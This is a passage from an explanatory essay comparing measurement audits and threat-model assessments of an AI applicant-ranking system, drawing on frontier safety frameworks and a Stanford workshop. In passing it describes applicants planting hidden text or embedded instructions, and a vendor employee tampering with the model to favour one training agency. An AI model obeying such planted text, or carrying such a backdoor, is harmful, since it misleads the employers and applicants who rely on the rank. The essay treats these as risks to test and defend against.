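| Advice that has become automatic rejection | Measurement audit | The logs show what recruiters do. |
| Applicants gaming the input | Both | It is an irrelevant influence on the rank and also a form of attack. |
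| Data theft | Threat-model assessment | It leaves the ranks unchanged. |
| A tampered model | Threat-model assessment | Checks on access and model versions can expose it. |
| People who no longer apply because they expect rejection | Neither | They appear in no application records and attack nothing. |
| The same capable people rejected by every employer that uses the model | Neither | Each assessment covers one employer. |

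Some of these results depend on how thorough the teams are. A threat assessor could find the unstable ranks by asking whether applicants might exploit them. If a weak applicant has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the top 5,000, applying five times under different names would raise that chance to 41 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent.

A measurement auditor might also notice tampering that changes many ranks. But suppose the vendor's employee altered the model to favour anyone who mentions a particular training agency, and one applicant in 1,000 does. A random sample of 500 applications would have a 61 per cent chance of including none that mention the agency.

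Attempts to game the input show why the two teams should talk to each other. Roy and colleagues note that a request to waive a required qualification is an attack when an ordinary recruiter makes it but legitimate when an authorised administrator does. A threat assessor who counted only refusals would give a perfect score to a system that administrators couldn't override.

### The main differences

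| | Measurement audit | Threat-model assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting question | Does the score capture what the decision requires? | Who or what could cause harm, and how? |
| Unit examined | A label, a score and its use in one setting | A path from a person, accident or model to a harm |
| Evidence needed | Outcomes, repeated scores and decision logs | Tests of abilities and safeguards, and knowledge of attackers |
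| Rare or future harm | Hard to assess, because there are few or no outcomes | Assessed through scenarios, with very uncertain estimates |
| Harm from ordinary intended use | The main concern | Often out of scope |
| Who must cooperate | The developer, for the label, and the deployer, for the logs | The developer, security staff and experts on the threat |
| What a pass means | The score suits this use, for the people and period tested | Assessors found no unacceptable risk among the threats they listed |

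Relying on a pass from a test for dangerous abilities also requires an assumption about the future. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), safety cases often rely on evaluators seeing weaker forms of a dangerous ability before the full version appears. Similarly, a measurement audit relies on next year's applicants and recruiters resembling this year's.

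### Where should an assessment start?

#### With a defined use

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that assessing a general-purpose model's risks is intractable unless someone defines where and how people will use it. The idea comes from self-driving cars, whose engineers specify an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a car is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city in the snow. Similarly, if the call centre used one language model to write job adverts and to rank applicants, the model would need a separate assessment for each use.

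Khlaaf also thinks threat models shouldn't be the main tool for studying the harm AI does. Security engineers use them to protect a system from its surroundings, whereas safety engineers try to prevent the system from harming what is around it. A security threat model would help protect the ranking from dishonest applicants, but it wouldn't cover the harm the ranking does to honest ones. Khlaaf prefers to start with hazards, which are any conditions that can lead to harm, even when the system does exactly what its owner intended. Threats are one kind of hazard, so a safety assessment can include a threat model. This dispute is partly about words, since AI developers now often include accidents and the model's own behaviour in their threat models.

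The developer of a general-purpose model can't list all its uses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies adapt these models for many sectors and build them into other products, so it's hard to say where one system ends and another begins. Khlaaf answers that aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs, not vehicles in general, and that assessors needn't evaluate a model for every conceivable task. This argument is convincing for a hiring system but much less so for misuse, because criminals won't keep to the uses a developer has written down.

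#### With a harm

Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang want assessors to start with a harm and work back through the people, organisations and technology that produce it. In *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they liken current practice to the response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system for New Orleans, but weak public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths.

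Threat modelling is also supposed to start with a harm. Mulligan, Marda and Wang argue that AI companies and government institutes instead start with what a model can do, imagine how that could lead to disaster, and look for remedies mainly in the model. Rismani and colleagues found in their review of ethics measures that measurement research can be just as narrow.

At the call centre, this approach might start with capable carers who can't get interviews. The label is one cause. Others are the fixed shifts that led earlier carers to leave and the lack of time to read more than 5,000 applications. Offering flexible shifts might help carers more than retraining the model.

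The essay's example is sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent. AI developers can remove such images from training data, but payment companies can also cut off the sites that sell them, and the law can make platforms take them down. Working back from the harm works here because victims can describe what happened to them, but it's harder when the harm has never occurred.

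#### With a scenario

Frontier safety researchers argue that some harms are too severe to justify waiting for outcome data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) explains a limit of ordinary risk analysis. With frontier AI, analysts may not even be able to list the events whose probabilities they want to estimate. A drug regulator, by contrast, may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but it knows what liver damage is and how to count it.

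One proposal is to have one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. The teams would repeat this regularly so that fewer possible disasters go unimagined. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A government exercise asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a specific street corner in Atlanta. Keeping the teams separate should make the underwriters less likely to overestimate the probability of a vivid scenario, but nobody can check their estimates against a record of similar events.

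Expert surveys have the same problem. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of AI experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Taken together, these estimates would imply a more than 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe if the 18 risks were independent. The risks probably overlap, which would lower that figure. The estimates are useful for deciding what to investigate first, but they are weak evidence of how likely a disaster is.

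Researchers can study some of the steps towards a disaster directly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about human extinction, but warns that the evidence has limits. For example, a test might show that a model can break into a server, but not what would happen if it did.

### Common ground at Stanford

In November 2023, a workshop at Stanford University brought together AI safety researchers and people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. In *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, Valenzuela and Harding (2024) report an argument from the workshop that applies to both fields, and credit it to the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his colleague Simon Zhuang.

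Suppose somebody cares about several things but can only tell a machine to optimise some of them. Under certain assumptions, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the machine will eventually make that person's situation arbitrarily bad, because it sacrifices whatever the proxy leaves out. A simplified example shows how. A call centre divides ten units of effort between speed, *s*, and helpfulness, *h*, and the true value of its service is

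U = ln *s* + ln *h*, where *s* + *h* = 10

An equal split gives U = 3.2. A manager who measures only speed will move effort away from helpfulness. U drops to 2.2 at *s* = 9 and to −2.3 at *s* = 9.99. As *h* approaches zero, U falls without limit, although the measured speed keeps improving.

Hadfield-Menell then applied the result to groups of people. If each person cares about something different and the system ignores what one of them wants, that person eventually ends up worse off than before, rather than only missing out on the benefits. This is a reason to include more people when choosing the objective. Workshop participants noted that the proof may not apply to real systems, because it assumes that the things people value are independent. For instance, if unhelpful calls led customers to ring back, a manager who wanted speed would have a reason to keep calls somewhat helpful.

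Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented a practical attempt at inclusion in which about 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a language model and proposed new ones. A model trained on the resulting rules performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's own rules and showed slightly less bias on the BBQ benchmark, though a good BBQ score can have more than one explanation.

### Testing two common claims

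#### "Measurement audits cannot address catastrophic risk"

Some audits need outcome data, which isn't available for every risk. For example, nobody can check whether a risk score for AI-assisted pandemics is well calibrated. Studying a model's labels won't show who wants to start such a pandemic either.

But the claim leaves out the measurements inside safety assessments. Ziosi and colleagues point out that frontier developers mostly use a model's capabilities as a proxy for risk. US aviation regulators instead limit the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight hour. A capability threshold doesn't account for other things that affect the danger, such as who the attackers are and how well their targets can defend themselves. A measurement auditor can identify those gaps and check whether the capability test is valid without waiting for a catastrophe.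 Going by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument, a badly chosen proxy could also contribute to a catastrophe if a powerful enough system optimised it.

#### "Threat models ignore everyday harm"

The method doesn't require this, since an assessor can list unfair rejection as a harm and trace how it happens. Khlaaf gives a similar example, a language model whose biased output harms some groups more than others, and rates the hazard's severity as "critical", the second-highest of four levels.

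The claim is much closer to true for frontier developers' frameworks. OpenAI's criteria for the risks it tracks, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, require a harm to be severe, "net new" and either immediate or impossible to remedy. If the call centre's ranking unfairly rejected 200 capable carers a year, the harm would be far less severe than thousands of deaths, and it would not be "net new", because employers rejected carers before AI existed. Even if 500 employers used the same model with the same result, the 100,000 rejections a year would not meet the criteria.

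Frontier frameworks, which address extreme risks, leave out some of the risks with the best evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) puts bias, scams and privacy violations among the harms with clear and established evidence, and biological attacks and loss of control among those whose evidence is growing but unclear. Developers can reasonably reply that discrimination law already covers hiring, and that a framework for extreme risks isn't meant to be a company's only safety work. But if policymakers treat these frameworks as the whole of AI safety, nobody may be responsible for the harms they leave out.

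### A combined procedure

The call centre could get most of the benefit of both methods from one assessment, carried out in this order:

1. Define the use: which jobs and applicants the ranking covers, who sees it, and what decision it informs.
2. List the harms that matter, with the help of recruiters and rejected applicants, and map the people, rules and software that could contribute to each.
3. Put every hazard in one register, whether it comes from ordinary use, an accident, an attack or the model's own behaviour. Khlaaf's categories can serve as prompts. They cover the application, the people involved, the points where something could go wrong, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and assets such as data.
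4. Secure applicants' data before testing begins, then check the label, the reliability of the ranks and their validity for different groups.
5. Test the attacks on the register, including unauthorised requests and changes to the model. Repeat step 4 after adding any safeguard.
6. Decide which risks are acceptable and who will reduce the others, then run a limited pilot with decision logs.
7. Repeat the relevant steps when the model, the decision, the applicants or the known threats change.

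Reliability tests have to come before attack tests because an assessor needs to know how much ranks move by chance. If an unchanged application often moves by 300 places, a rise of 200 in one trial with hidden text could be chance. Safeguards can also damage the measurement. A filter that deletes suspicious text from CVs might remove the qualifications of an applicant who has worked on AI systems, which is why step 5 includes a return to step 4.

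#### What it would cost

There is little evidence on what audits cost. In the study by Roy and colleagues, 15 experts had to review the job descriptions and CVs, which gives an idea of the effort involved in the technical tests alone. Research cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay estimates that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU could need hundreds of employees for public audits of advanced models.

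Suppose the combined procedure takes the call centre 85 working days at $1,000 a day. That $85,000 is $4.25 for each of its 20,000 applications. A small firm with the same bill and only 200 applications would pay $425 for each, so it would probably skip the assessment or rely on the vendor's word. It would make sense for the vendor to pay once for the tests that are the same for every customer, such as those for embedded instructions, and for each employer to check its own label, logs and cut-off.

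#### Where it could fail

The company could define the use too narrowly. If it describes the ranking as "advice to recruiters" and the assessors never ask for the logs, they will approve a system that differs from the one in use. The vendor could refuse to reveal how it trained the model, or update it so often that the test results are soon out of date.

A single register can also hide everyday harms. Khlaaf's method ranks hazards by severity and likelihood but leaves open how to estimate likelihood. An assessor who gives a catastrophic attack even a small invented probability could push unfair rejections to the bottom of the list, although there is far better evidence for unfair rejections. Ranking the two kinds of harm separately and setting aside part of the budget for each would be safer.

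The second and third steps depend on people's ability to foresee harm. At the Stanford workshop, Shalaleh Rismani presented a hazard analysis that, like this procedure, starts with losses and then examines how a system could cause them. Valenzuela and Harding note that the analysis assumes people already know which losses they care about and have some control over the system, and that it can work poorly for open-ended systems such as chatbots.

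The procedure would still miss people who have stopped applying, unless the company surveyed people outside its applicant pool. Only someone with data from many employers, such as a regulator, could discover that the same people are being rejected everywhere. Assessing the ranking also would not show whether criminals could use the underlying language model for fraud or cyberattacks. The model's developer would have to assess that separately, even if the call centre had carefully defined its own use.
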